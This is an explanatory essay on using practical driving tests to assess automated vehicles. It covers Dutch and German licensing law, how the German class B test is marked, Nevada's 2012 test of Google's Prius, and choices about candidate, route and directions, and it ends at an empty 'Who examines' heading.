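# Driving Tests as a Benchmark for Automated Vehicles

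## Driving licences, vehicle approval and levels of automation

In a practical driving test, an official examiner decides on public roads whether a learner drives well enough to go out alone. Most countries require a pass before they issue a driving licence. Self-driving cars have raised the question of whether a machine could take the same test, and what a regulator could learn from the result. Dutch officials have worked on versions of the idea since about 2018. It appeals partly because nearly everyone knows what a driving test is, while few people could follow an engineer's safety file.

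The candidate would be an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, without a person watching the road. Most systems that carmakers sell today are driver assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a person to watch the road and remain the responsible driver. The law treats driver licensing and vehicle approval separately, which complicates any attempt to examine how a car, rather than a person, drives.

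### One office for drivers, another for vehicles

When the mayor of Mannheim banned Karl Benz's noisy and smelly Patent Motorwagen from the city's main roads, Benz asked the Grand Duchy of Baden for a permit and got one in 1888. McLachlan (2022), in *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve*, treats it as the world's first driving licence, but notes that it mainly let the vehicle onto the roads and did little to certify Benz as a driver. Permits for people came later, and many of them did not require any driving skill. Britons could buy a licence for five shillings from 1903, but new drivers did not have to show that they could drive until 1935. France introduced a certificate of competence in 1893, and Germany began to test drivers in 1903.

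Modern law assigns driver testing and vehicle approval to separate bodies. In the Netherlands, the CBR examines drivers. It holds more than 1.7 million theory and practical examinations a year for private and professional drivers and assesses the medical fitness of almost 800,000 people, according to *Stand van Uitvoering 2025*, a report by the Dutch transport ministry's agencies on their work. The RDW, the vehicle authority, decides which vehicles may use public roads, and Government of the Netherlands' *Self-driving vehicles* includes self-driving cars and lorries in that role. The RDW's main instrument is type approval, a decision that a vehicle model or system meets the technical rules and may go on sale. One approval covers every car of the model and, under European rules, normally allows sale throughout the EU. Germany also separates the two tasks. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal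 motor transport authority, approves vehicle types, while examiners from organisations such as TÜV and DEKRA test learners.

Separating vehicle approval from driver licensing works because each office can rely on the other's result. Engineers can measure how quickly a car's brakes stop it without considering who will drive, and an examiner can check whether a learner gives way to a cyclist without knowing anything about brakes.

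A self-driving car does not fit this arrangement. Software determines whether it gives way to a cyclist, and because the software is part of the vehicle, the RDW has to assess it. Yet CBR examiners judge this kind of behaviour every working day. In *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2024), a letter to parliament, transport minister Mark Harbers conceded that vehicle safety and driving behaviour cannot be assessed separately in these systems. He added that road managers have to say where such a car makes sense at all. *Onderzoek naar systeemverantwoordelijkheid van de zelfrijdende auto* (Groenendijk, Kalfsbeek et al., 2019) reported that Dutch officials were already judging trials on public roads on vehicle, behaviour and infrastructure together.

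Reorganising the offices would not be enough, because the law is written for human drivers. Dutch traffic law allows only qualified people to drive, and it treats the person behind the wheel, not the car, as the road user. Fines and prosecutions likewise apply to people, or to companies responsible for people's conduct, so it is unclear whom to punish if a car runs a red light with nobody steering.

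### A licence for the car

One answer is to license the car itself. At a trade fair in Amsterdam in 2018, Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, then transport minister, promised requirements amounting to a driving licence, "Not for the driver – but for the car itself!" Slides from the RDW describe the authority's planned steps towards such a licence. Under the exemptions of the time, a person in the car was an active part of the safety case (the argument that a trial is safe enough to run) and was the legal driver. Under a new law on experiments, that person could supervise from a distance and would still be the legal driver. Under a vehicle driving licence, no human would be part of the safety case, and the system would be the legal driver. RDW (2018) also expected regulation to move from checking technical requirements to judging performance, with more attention to vehicles already in use.

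The CBR also took up the idea. Oostvogels's *CBR denkt na over S-rijbewijs, voor autonome auto's* reports that René Claesen, the CBR's manager for research and development, described an "S" licence for which an autonomous car would sit an examination. Claesen reasoned that the examination would check whether the car drives well, just as it now does for human candidates. Techzine's *Self-propelled cars will also have to take a driving test later on* explains that the letter stands for software, and mentions a possible extra examination for owners. Claesen called it a test phase and warned that current knowledge might be out of date within two years.

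The analogy with a driving licence is weaker because a vehicle's software can change after approval, a problem Van Nieuwenhuizen recognised early. The trade publication Computable reported that she wanted authorities to test the software again after updates, which carmakers send out wirelessly throughout a vehicle's life. An update can change a whole fleet's driving overnight, whereas a person drives much the same way the day after passing a test.

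The Netherlands has not yet created a driving licence for automated vehicles, but the ministry has put RDW and CBR staff on one team to assess the first Dutch application for type approval of such a vehicle. By May 2026, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), the two bodies were writing assessment frameworks together. An automated vehicle must demonstrably behave like a careful and competent driver. A driving examiner would recognise that standard, but it is now part of vehicle approval, and somebody still has to work out how to measure a car against a description of a person. The work is somewhat urgent because the European rules in force in May covered only limited series in four uses, and the ministry expected manufacturers to be able to apply under broader United Nations rules from about the start of 2027.

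### Who has to watch the road

How much a car's driving needs to be tested depends on what the person inside still has to do. The usual scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle does all of it everywhere. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. An SAE chart described in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking colours the levels in two groups, those that need human supervision and those that do not.

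Driving is supervised when a person must watch continuously and step in at once when needed, and unsupervised when nobody has that duty. *Zelfrijdende voertuigen* (2022), a factsheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes the three levels of automation that matter most here.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches throughout. For example, a commuter's car might keep to its lane and hold its distance from the lorry in front. Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Supervised are both Level 2 systems, and FSD Supervised works on city streets as well as motorways. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel with FSD Supervised, but the car monitors whether they are paying attention, and the human is still legally the driver.

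At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may stop supervising it, but must take over when those conditions end. SWOV's example is a car that drives itself on the motorway until it rains hard or the lane markings disappear.

At Level 4 the car also drives itself only under certain conditions, but nobody has to take over when those conditions end. For instance, the car can park itself before then. A driverless taxi that serves one city is a familiar example.

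Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they built the system. An automated taxi's domain might be the streets of one city centre, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, with no snow. Ordinary driving licences have few such limits. Someone who passes the test on a dry morning may legally drive over a mountain pass in a snowstorm that night. Anyone setting a test for a car therefore has to decide whether to examine it only inside its domain, which is the easier test, or wherever a learner might have to go.

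The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 has caused the most difficulty. When SAE and the International Organization for Standardization revised the scale together in 2021, the main change was clearer language on this distinction, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Systems that a driver switches on and off also raise legal problems. In 2024 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat considered treating whoever switches the system on as the driver, with all a driver's duties. That would fit existing law and could work within a few years. But the manufacturer designs such a system so that the driver need not attend to traffic, and a court might then punish someone for a mistake they had no power to prevent. The other option was to keep these systems off Dutch roads until the law was ready, which would restrict free trade within the EU and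 so need strong justification. The first option seems harder to justify as the systems improve, because drivers then have even less reason to watch the road.

A level of automation describes duties rather than skill. A Level 2 system might drive across a city for an hour without correction and would still be Level 2, because its driver must keep watching. A system at a higher level can also drive poorly. The small automated shuttles that SWOV described in 2022 averaged less than 21 kilometres an hour and braked to a stop whenever they detected something within a certain distance, which tempted other drivers into dangerous overtaking. Most examiners would probably mark down a learner who drove like that.

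### The steps to a human licence

For people, the practical test is one step among several, and each step should establish something different:

- Minimum age: the learner is mature enough to take responsibility for a car.
- Eyesight: the learner can see signs, traffic and pedestrians in time to react.
- Theory test: the learner knows the rules and the common dangers.
- Instruction: the learner has practised in real traffic while someone more experienced kept things safe.
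- Practical test: the learner can put all this together on the road without help.
- Probation: the new driver goes on driving properly once the examiner has left the car.
- Withdrawal: a driver who becomes unfit, or keeps breaking the rules, stops driving.

Countries weight these steps differently. Germany requires lessons with a licensed driving instructor, in a car with a second set of pedals on the passenger side. In the Netherlands only the examinations are compulsory so far, though Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *New rules for driving instructors and driving tests* announces compulsory lessons, with driving in the dark among the requirements. In Belgium, according to Autoveiligheid's *Cat. B*, learners can either take at least 20 hours of lessons with a recognised driving school and then practise alone from the age of 18, or practise with a companion from 17. Either way, they must practise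 for at least five months before the practical test.

The EU's new driving licence directive requires theory tests to cover driver assistance and automated systems, according to the Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant (2025). Dutch candidates have been allowed to use assistance systems in the practical test since 2016, and since 2024 the examiner has discussed their use with the candidate before the drive.

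CBR's *Programma van Toetsing en Afsluiting rijopleiding B* (2024) describes the practical test as a final assessment of whether a candidate is competent enough to apply for a car licence, judged by the standard of a competent beginner. The Dutch standard for automated vehicles is a careful and competent driver, with no allowance for inexperience. A car could therefore conceivably meet the test's standard but not the one for automated vehicles.

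Driving tests cannot identify the people who will later crash. An Australian parliamentary committee, quoted by McLachlan, concluded in 1982 that no known test could refuse licences to the people most likely to have accidents without also refusing very large numbers who would never have one. Tests have changed since then, but licensing systems still check drivers after they pass, which is consistent with that finding. German beginners spend two years on probation, and any German driver who collects eight penalty points loses the licence. The CBR investigates drivers whose fitness or skill is in doubt nearly 25,000 times a year. New Zealand went further in 1987 with graduated licensing, under which novices first drive with an experienced companion and then alone, within limits on engine power, speed, passengers and night driving that are similar to an automated vehicle's operational design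 domain.

Some of these steps are already covered for cars. Engineers at the vehicle authority are responsible for checking that cameras and other sensors have enough range, much as an optician checks a learner's eyes. The age requirement has no sensible equivalent. Neither the old vehicle rules nor the old driver rules covered the practical test for a machine. Could an automated driving system pass the test that a learner has to pass? If it fails, should it drive only with a person watching, or not at all?

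## How the German practical driving test is run and marked

Germany's authorities have put most of the practical driving test in writing, so an outsider can follow fairly closely what an examiner does. The legal basis is the licensing ordinance, the Fahrerlaubnis-Verordnung. The federal government's online edition, Gesetze im Internet's *Verordnung über die Zulassung von Personen zum Straßenverkehr* (2010), includes amendments up to August 2026. Annex 7 sets out the length of the test for class B (the ordinary car licence), the roads and manoeuvres it includes, and the grounds for failing. The transport ministry's examination guideline adds detail, and its catalogue of driving tasks contains the marking criteria.

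The current form of the test dates from the start of 2021, when the practical test got its own guideline. For years before that, one document had covered all driving tests (Bundestag research service, 2021). *Revision zur Praktischen Fahrerlaubnisprüfung* (Sturzbecher, Luniak and Mörl) contains an earlier version of the catalogue, dated August 2014, and examiners tried out the new procedure in about 9,000 real tests in four regions. The new test takes longer than the old one, which adds up to about 264,000 extra hours a year for the public, according to government papers for the Bundesrat (2018), the chamber that represents the federal states.

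### The examiner, the car and the route

During the test, the driving instructor sits in the front passenger seat with the dual controls. The examiner normally sits in the back, gives directions and marks the drive. TÜV Saarland's *Driving licence test* explains that its examiners need a degree in mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering and several months of training, and must pass an examination before the state authority. An engineer who has spent years marking learners is probably about as well placed as anyone to judge how an automated car drives.

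The candidate must provide the car, which in practice comes from the driving school. It must have left-hand drive, at least four seats and a top speed of at least 130 km/h, so the slow automated shuttles described earlier would probably not qualify. The instructor's pedals must trigger a sound or a light so the examiner can tell when the instructor has braked. Once the test has begun, nobody may change the car's equipment, and the candidate may switch cars only after an unforeseeable defect.

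State authorities choose the towns where tests take place. A town qualifies if its road network, signs and traffic let examiners test all the essential situations. Candidates take the test where they live, study or work, or in a nearby test town. The examiner decides the time, the starting point and the route. About half of the driving time should be outside built-up areas, if possible on motorways or similar roads.

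No two candidates get quite the same test. *Praktische Fahrerlaubnisprüfung* (2010), a report from the federal road research institute, describes the test as a work sample in real traffic that examiners can only partly standardise. In half an hour, one learner might meet a school bus and a level crossing while another meets neither.

### Vehicle checks and basic manoeuvres

A class B test lasts at least 55 minutes, of which at least 30 are spent driving in traffic. The rest is for preparation, basic manoeuvres and the result. The candidate starts by adjusting the seat, mirrors, head restraint and belt. The examiner may also ask the candidate to check something like the tyres, lights or fluid levels. Only candidates for lorry, bus and tractor licences must complete a formal departure check.

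Each class B candidate then performs three basic manoeuvres at low speed, on a quiet and preferably level street or square. The examiner picks one of these two:

- reversing to the right into a side road, junction or driveway
- reversing into a parking space parallel to the kerb

and two of these three:

- turning the car round
- driving into a perpendicular or angled parking space
- braking as hard as the car can

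At least one test in three must include hard braking, according to the booklet *Fahraufgaben Klasse B/BE*, in which the driving-school publisher Degener reproduces the catalogue. The ordinary traffic rules still apply, so a candidate who pulls away from the kerb without indicating makes a mistake even in an empty street. The candidate may repeat each manoeuvre once.

### Sixteen driving tasks and five areas of competence

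For the drive itself, the catalogue sorts traffic into 16 driving tasks:

- joining from an acceleration lane, leaving by a deceleration lane, and changing lanes
- driving through bends
- passing obstacles and narrow places, and overtaking
- crossing junctions, turning right, turning left, and pulling out onto a road
- using roundabouts
- crossing railway lines, and driving near trams or tram tracks
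- passing bus and tram stops, and approaching pedestrian crossings
- driving straight ahead

Each task has a sequence of steps. In a bend, for example, the candidate should notice the signs for it, watch how traffic develops, adjust speed, check whether that speed suits the road surface and surroundings, correct it if necessary, position the car in the lane and drive through. Hairpins have extra requirements because an oncoming vehicle may need part of the candidate's lane. The catalogue omits details such as the weather and presupposes caution, consideration and anticipation.

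For every task, the examiner watches five areas of competence: traffic observation, positioning, speed, communication with other road users, and operation of the car, including economical driving. *Einsatz von Fahrerassistenzsystemen in der praktischen Fahrerlaubnisprüfung* (Kaup, 2024), a set of slides for driving instructors by the head of TÜV SÜD's driver-testing department, lists these areas. Sixteen tasks and five areas give 80 combinations, though one drive will not cover them all.

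The examiner records observations from this grid on a tablet. Normal driving is the default, and the catalogue has no separate criteria for it. The examiner can record above-average performance, minor faults, serious faults, and serious faults that end the test at once. A mistake counts as minor or serious depending on how dangerous it could have been.

### How faults add up

The rules on following distance show how faults are graded. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres of at least half their speed in km/h, so at 100 km/h they need 50 metres. In the bend task, letting the gap drop to between 25 and 50 metres is a minor fault if the candidate promptly corrects it and a serious one if not. Falling below 25 metres, which is less than a second of travel, is a serious fault even if the candidate promptly corrects it, and otherwise ends the test. Degener treats these figures as guidance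 for the examiner. A shorter gap can be acceptable in dense, slow traffic, and a longer one may be necessary in poor visibility.

Examiners grade stop-line overruns on a similar scale. An overrun is slight if the bumper extends past the line but the front wheels stop before or on it, and considerable if they stop beyond it. Both measurements, the gap and the wheel position, would work equally well for a driverless car.

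Under the ordinance, a candidate fails by committing a fault that ends the test immediately, or by repeating or accumulating minor or serious faults that would not normally be enough alone. The ordinance does not say how many of these faults are too many, so the examiner decides. The theory test, by contrast, has a fixed limit. It has 30 questions worth 110 points, and a candidate may lose up to ten points, but not by getting two five-point questions wrong. Anyone who marks an automated car's driving by the German rules will have to judge how many faults are too many, as the examiner does, or set their own limit.

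The faults that end a test depend on the driving task, and the catalogue lists them task by task. The bend task has several. The Freistaat Sachsen, the state of Saxony, names some blunter ones in its rules for people who want to drive emergency vehicles, and the same mistakes are fatal in a class B test. Together with the rules on basic manoeuvres, they give this list of failing faults:

- driving through a red light
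- ignoring a regulatory sign, the group that includes stop, give-way and no-entry signs
- not observing the traffic at all
- changing lanes without looking
- not reacting to children or frail people
- following at less than a quarter of the speed, in metres, without promptly correcting it
- hitting a person, a vehicle or another object during a basic manoeuvre
- endangering someone during a basic manoeuvre through poor observation
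- failing to do a basic manoeuvre cleanly at the second attempt

In practice, examiners also stop the drive when the candidate puts somebody in danger, or when the instructor has to brake or steer to prevent an accident. The candidate also fails for cheating, or if the instructor tries to deceive the examiner or makes it impossible to judge the candidate's driving.

Several faults that end the test have a milder version that is marked as a serious fault. In the bend task, looking only briefly at the course of the road is a serious fault, while not looking at all ends the test. Missing a sign that warns of the bend is a serious fault, but missing a regulatory sign ends the test. Drifting over the lane marking when the candidate could have avoided it is also a serious fault, but doing so once does not normally fail the candidate.

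Examiners also mark excessive caution, which matters for automated vehicles that tend to be hesitant. Degener's glossary gives the examples of a candidate who keeps following a vehicle at 40 km/h where the limit is 70 and overtaking would clearly be safe, and one who joins a 100 km/h road at less than 80 although the acceleration lane is long enough. Driving slowly without good reason counts as a fault because the candidate has not shown enough competence. On motorways, examiners judge this partly against the advisory speed of 130 km/h.

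Examiners also record good driving. For example, an examiner might note that the candidate recognised early that an oncoming car was using too much of the road in a bend, and reacted safely. But good driving does not cancel a failing fault. Under the ordinance, examiners must end the drive as soon as it is clear that the candidate does not meet the requirements, which might be after five minutes.

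At the end, the examiner announces the result and gives every candidate written feedback with recommendations. A class B test counts as one unit, so someone who parks perfectly and then runs a red light has to repeat the whole test. A candidate who fails normally has to wait at least two weeks before retaking it, or up to nine months after cheating. Candidates have to take the practical test within twelve months of passing the theory test.

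If the authority doubts that a licence holder can still drive properly, it can order a test drive. In *Anforderungen an eine Begutachtung nach Fahrprobe* (2021), Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) held that this drive has to meet essentially the same requirements as a practical test, and that short notes of the faults are enough documentation. Many years without an accident do not make up for driving badly in front of the expert. A good accident record would presumably not help a manufacturer either if its car failed on the road.

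### How many candidates fail

*Führerscheinerwerb in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 2025), a parliamentary question with the state government's reply, cites Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt failure rates of 41 per cent in the theory test and 30 per cent in the practical test. Examiners held 1.79 million practical tests in 2024, so at that rate more than half a million a year end in a fail. The 30 per cent figure is not specific to cars and may include motorcycles and lorries, for which pass rates can differ. It also probably counts attempts rather than people, so a learner who passes at the third attempt would be counted three times.

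The failure rate is nearly a third, even though the driving school must first confirm that the candidate has covered all the compulsory material and completed the training. Those who fail were judged ready, or at least let through, by a professional. Nerves explain some of the failures, and the variety of the routes probably explains some more.

The failure rate and the price of a licence have become political issues. DVR's *Führerscheinreform* (2026), from the German Road Safety Council, puts the average cost of a class B licence at 3,000 to 4,000 euros and mentions waiting times for tests and relatively high failure rates. Transport minister Patrick Schnieder presented reform plans in October 2025 and drafts in May 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat billigt ersten Teil der Führerschein-Reform* (2026), the Bundesrat approved the first part in November. In *Führerschein-Reform*, Schebitz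 (2026) expects changes to theory, test and costs from July 2027. A shorter practical test was among the ideas discussed, but in a December 2025 survey of 1,001 adults for the motoring club ACE, only 23 per cent supported cutting the driving time from 30 to 25 minutes. Once the test changes, anyone reporting that a car has passed it will need to specify the version.

### Driver assistance in the test

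German candidates have long been allowed to let the car's driver assistance systems do part of the driving in the test, and since 1 June 2022 they have had to use such systems. Since 1 January 2021 the driving school has had to give the examiner a data sheet listing the systems in the car, from simple cruise control to partly automated driving. The federal government's reasoning was that more and more people used these systems and that type approval would soon make some of them compulsory (Bundesrat, *Fünfzehnte Verordnung zur Änderung der Fahrerlaubnis-Verordnung und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2021).

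The examiner may ask only for systems that continuously control speed, steering or both. Kaup counts five:

- adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle in front
- active lane keeping
- active lane changing, in which the system steers the car into the next lane
- active parking assistance
- partly automated driving, which is Level 2

The examiner chooses one or two assistance systems, ideally one for speed and one for steering, and tells the candidate which near the start of the test. The candidate only has to switch each one on and off once. Candidates may use other systems on their own initiative, but the ordinance leaves the final decision on continuous assistance to the examiner. An examiner would probably refuse a request to let a Level 2 system drive for the whole half-hour.

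The examiner marks faults the same way whether the candidate or an assistance system was controlling the car. If adaptive cruise control follows the car in front too closely and the candidate does not intervene, the examiner records the same fault as if the candidate had been working the pedals. The candidate must recognise when the system cannot meet the requirements of a driving task and override it immediately. A candidate can receive a serious fault even when the system behaves exactly as the manufacturer's manual describes. Being distracted from the road by fumbling with the controls is a separate minor fault.

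Automatic emergency braking works differently because the candidate does not choose when it activates. Activation is not in itself a fault, but the examiner considers whether a mistake by the candidate led to it. A pedestrian might have stepped out from behind a van, or the candidate might have been looking at the dashboard.

Unlike Germany, Austria rules out systems that carry out a test task themselves, such as automatic parking, according to a handbook for examiners available from the chamber of commerce WKO. Austrian examiners want to see that the person can park, whereas German examiners assess whether the person parked safely with the equipment on board. The Austrian view seems better suited to a licence that also covers old cars with no assistance. The German approach is easier to apply to automated vehicles, since its criteria already cover stretches of road on which software did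 the steering.

The candidate gets the mark however well or badly the system drives, because the candidate alone is responsible. The German rules provide no way to record that the car did something well.

### What the test takes for granted about the candidate

Some requirements make sense only for a person, beginning with those that apply before the drive. Besides the eye test, an applicant needs a first-aid course of nine 45-minute units and a biometric photograph, and the examiner checks the candidate's identity card or passport. An examiner who notices signs of physical or mental unfitness must inform the licensing authority. The Austrian handbook also covers clothing that can get in the way of driving, such as a hat pulled down over the forehead, a long scarf or clumsy shoes. If the candidate refuses to deal with a serious problem of this kind, the examiner should not go ahead with the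 test.

In the car, the best-known example is the shoulder check, a glance into the area that the mirrors do not show. AutoScout24's *Mentale Vorbereitung für die praktische Fahrschulprüfung*, a guide for nervous learners, advises candidates to use all the mirrors and the shoulder check in the basic manoeuvres. The examiner cannot see what a learner has noticed, but can see the head turn. An automated car with cameras on every side has no head to turn, so marking it down for a missing shoulder check would make no sense, but it should still be marked down for ignoring a cyclist whom the check would have revealed.

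The catalogue contains a way round this. Recognising a bend late is a minor fault, which the examiner infers from the candidate's driving. The examiner can make the same inference about a car that brakes too late for a bend, whatever its sensors registered. Most of the five areas divide in this way, as the table shows.

| What the examiner marks | Requires a human body | Visible in how the car moves |
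|---|---|---|
| Traffic observation | Mirror glances, shoulder check | Slowing in time for a bend, giving way |
| Positioning | Nothing | Lane position, gaps, stopping at the line |
| Speed | Nothing | Keeping to limits, joining briskly, not dawdling |
| Communication | Eye contact, hand signals | Indicators, use of the horn |
| Operation of the car | Seat and belt adjustment, attention while using controls | Smooth braking, economical driving |
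| Cooperation with the examiner | Hearing directions, answering questions about the car | Following the route |

The criteria for positioning and speed are the most precise, and they apply to automated vehicles almost unchanged. Observation is harder to assess, because two of the failing faults, not observing the traffic and changing lanes without looking, depend on where the candidate looks. An examiner could count an automated car's lane change as blind if it forced a vehicle behind to brake sharply or swerve, signs the catalogue already uses to judge whether the gap to the rear was far too small. But a learner who changes lanes without looking fails even if the lane is empty, and an examiner in the back seat would notice nothing unusual if an automated car did the equivalent.

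Following the examiner's instructions is a minor problem by comparison. A person told to "turn left at the next junction" must understand the instruction, find the junction and decide whether the turn is legal and safe. An automated car could receive the route through its navigation system, but it would still have to find the junction and judge the turn. The hard-braking exercise would lose most of its usefulness, because it partly tests whether a beginner dares to press the pedal all the way down, and the vehicle authority has already measured the car's brakes.

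## Setting a driving test for a car: candidate, route and examiner

The German licensing ordinance specifies nearly everything about a learner's test, from the length of the drive to who picks the route. An authority that wants to test an automated driving system has to decide these points again, starting with what counts as the candidate. Nevada did so in 2012, with considerable help from the applicant.

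### Nevada examines a Prius

On 1 May 2012, two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sat in the back of a Toyota Prius in Las Vegas that Google had equipped to drive itself. They were Bruce Breslow, a sportscaster and politician who then headed the department, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing. Chris Urmson of Google's self-driving project sat behind the wheel in case anything went wrong, with the engineer Anthony Levandowski beside him. Nevada soon announced that the car had passed. The conditions of the test became public only in 2014, when the journalist Mark Harris described the driving log and related emails in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. He had obtained them under freedom-of-information law.

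Google had mapped the area beforehand and chosen the route, and the DMV agreed to it. Google told the officials that its cars did not drive in snow, ice or dense fog, and that its staff took over at railway crossings without signals. It described roundabouts as particularly challenging, partly because many drivers do not know the rules. Breslow wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant over a roundabout if the applicant said the vehicle could not handle one yet. The DMV's form had entries for roundabouts, railway crossings, unpaved roads, school zones and shopping centres, but the Prius encountered none of these.

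For each situation on the form, the examiners recorded whether the car drove by itself, needed some assistance or handed over completely. Most of the 22-kilometre drive went well. The Prius handled four-way stops around the Strip, stopped for pedestrians and merged smoothly onto a freeway. Breslow found it "extra cautious" at crosswalks and perhaps overly cautious at some traffic lights. When a bicycle weaved ahead, the car dropped back and then passed safely, and it correctly anticipated a pedestrian who ran across the street.

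The Prius did worse at construction work that partly blocked the road. It switched back and forth between autonomous and manual modes and braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take control. Wojcik also noted that the car needed help with some turns, but did not say why. Harris counts two takeovers in all. The car would probably have failed the German test on the same drive. Urmson may not have prevented an accident, since the car had already stopped, but the German catalogue lists passing obstacles as a driving task, and a learner has not completed that task if the instructor has to finish it.

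After another test in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the licence, and the Prius got number plate AU-001. Garthwaite (2012) explained in *Google Gets First Driverless Car License* that the state had licensed the car as a test vehicle. According to KQED, Nevada's rules required two people in such a car at all times, one behind the wheel and one watching a screen that showed the planned route and the hazards ahead. So the officials only had to decide whether Google's staff could go on testing on public roads. Two takeovers are much less alarming for that purpose, and they gave some evidence that Urmson was doing his job.

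Most people who heard that a car had passed a driving test would assume that the examiner chose the route and that nobody helped the car. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists. That is a good reason to use them, but a lenient test can lead people to trust a car more than they should. An authority can reduce this risk by publishing the route, the excluded conditions and every takeover with the result, details that a journalist took more than two years to obtain in Nevada.

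### What counts as the candidate

A human licence lets a person drive any car in the class, but software may well drive differently if engineers move it to a car with fewer cameras or with cameras mounted lower down. The candidate therefore has to be a combination of hardware and software, which the authority can define narrowly or broadly.

The narrowest choice is to test a single car, like the Nevada Prius. That suits a prototype but would be wasteful for a production model, since two cars with the same sensors and software should drive nearly alike. *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015) argues for testing on the grounds that sensors, maps and software vary between manufacturers, so performance on the road will vary too, as it does between people. This supports examining one car of each model, as in type approval.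 That would not detect sensors that have become dirty or worn on a particular car, but a regular vehicle inspection could catch these more cheaply than a driving examiner.

Software updates make it hard to decide which versions of a car a pass should cover. In an interview with Martin (2018), *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, Missy Cummings, who studies automated systems, asked whether cars need a test for each new model or for every software upgrade, and said that nobody had the answer. The strictest rule would limit a pass to the exact version that the examiner saw. A manufacturer that sends out monthly updates for cars with four different sets of sensors would then need 48 examinations a year, and it might delay a useful safety fix. If a pass covered every later version, though, an update could impair the skills the car had shown in the test.

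As a compromise, the maker could declare what each update changes, and the authority could repeat the relevant parts of the test plus a few others of its choosing. This depends on the maker knowing what has changed, which is easy for a corrected speed limit but hard for a retrained neural network, because its behaviour may shift in places nobody intended. A full new test seems justified for that kind of update.

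The candidate can also include its maps. Google's Prius drove in an area Google had mapped, so the test showed little about how it would drive elsewhere. Sivak and Schoettle raised the same problem for roads that companies might never map in detail, such as private roads and parking structures. If a system needs a detailed map, its licence should probably apply only where the map exists and somebody keeps it up to date.

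When a system needs supervision, the person supervising it matters too. Researchers at IDA, an institute that advises the US government on defence, propose "evidence-based licensure", in which an authority licenses a system only within limits identified in testing. In some situations, the authority would certify only particular combinations of people and systems that work together dependably. On that view, the candidate that passed in Las Vegas was the Prius together with Urmson, who was at the wheel.

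### Route, weather and hour

German examiners decide when and where a test starts and which route it takes. If the company applying decides instead, the drive is safer for everyone on the road, because the company knows what its car can handle. It is also fairer in one sense, since there is little point in sending a city taxi over a mountain pass. But the company can rehearse the route, and it will leave out whatever its car does badly. Cummings (2016) complained in *Hands Off*, her testimony to the US Senate, that in robotics "demonstrations are substituted for rigorous testing". She wanted the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, to lead a programme that covered extreme conditions, including standing water and sudden downpours. In Google's Las Vegas test, the most useful information came from construction work, which the car met even though Google had chosen the route.

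This weakness is even greater in company-run licence tests, such as the one Hyundai held in Nevada. They are closer to advertising than to examinations, because the company can choose the examiner and decide what to publish.

An authority could instead ask the applicant to declare an operational design domain and let the examiner choose a route inside it on the day. The licence would cover only that domain. Sivak and Schoettle describe a version of this. If a maker trusts its vehicle in all conditions except darkness and snow, the vehicle would take a test without them and receive a provisional licence that excludes both. Once the maker had improved the hardware or software, the updated vehicle could take an unrestricted test. Breslow's leniency about roundabouts is sensible under such a rule, as long as the car then stays away from them. Google gave Nevada a written assurance that its cars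 could drive safely at roundabouts and had coped well with rain in California, but the examiners saw the car do neither.

The limits have to be wide enough to give the examiner a real choice. In a large city, no company can rehearse every possible combination of streets. With a shuttle that runs back and forth on one line, the examiner can vary only the hour, the weather and the traffic.

This arrangement resembles graduated licensing for young drivers, but Sivak and Schoettle think the reasoning behind graduated licensing does not apply to automated cars. A novice who drives by day for some months becomes readier to drive at night. They argue that an automated car does not, because night driving requires everything that day driving does, plus sensors that work in low light, and the car either has the necessary hardware and software or does not. Cummings nevertheless likes the comparison,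 because people gain trust in a system by seeing how it operates. The two views are fairly compatible, since the authority can learn about the car from a year of easy driving even if that year does not make the car any readier for harder conditions.

If a car's performance by day is a poor guide to its performance at night, a single drive cannot test much. Day and night, three kinds of weather (dry, rain and snow) and three kinds of road (town, country and motorway) give 18 combinations, each of which might need its own drive. Examiners also cannot choose the weather. Business Insider's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Not Always So Hands Off* noted that the conditions Google had excluded were no problem in Las Vegas in May, when the average temperature is about 31 °C and rain is very unlikely. An authority could book test dates in different seasons, which is slow, or license the car only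 for the weather in which it was tested. A third option is to replace the route with staged scenarios, as in the Michigan test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

### Giving directions

In a learner's test, the examiner calls out each turn shortly before the junction. With an automated car, the examiner could enter only a destination, as a taxi passenger would. That is realistic, but the route planner might replace a difficult left turn with three right turns, and the examiner would never see the left turn. Spoken commands would give the examiner full control of the route, but they would also test speech recognition, which has little to do with driving.

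The best way to set the route is probably to enter intermediate points one at a time, each far enough ahead for the car to change lanes. In the British test for human drivers, candidates similarly spend about 20 minutes following a sat nav or road signs. Manufacturers would have to provide an interface for the examiner, preferably the same one in every make. The examiner would need to keep the list of points secret until the drive began.

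Some directions come from outside the car, such as a traffic policeman's gestures, which Cummings listed in her 2016 testimony among the things that self-driving cars could not follow. Any learner is expected to understand these gestures, but an examiner could drive around for weeks without meeting a policeman directing traffic, so this part of the test would have to be held on a closed track.

### Who examines

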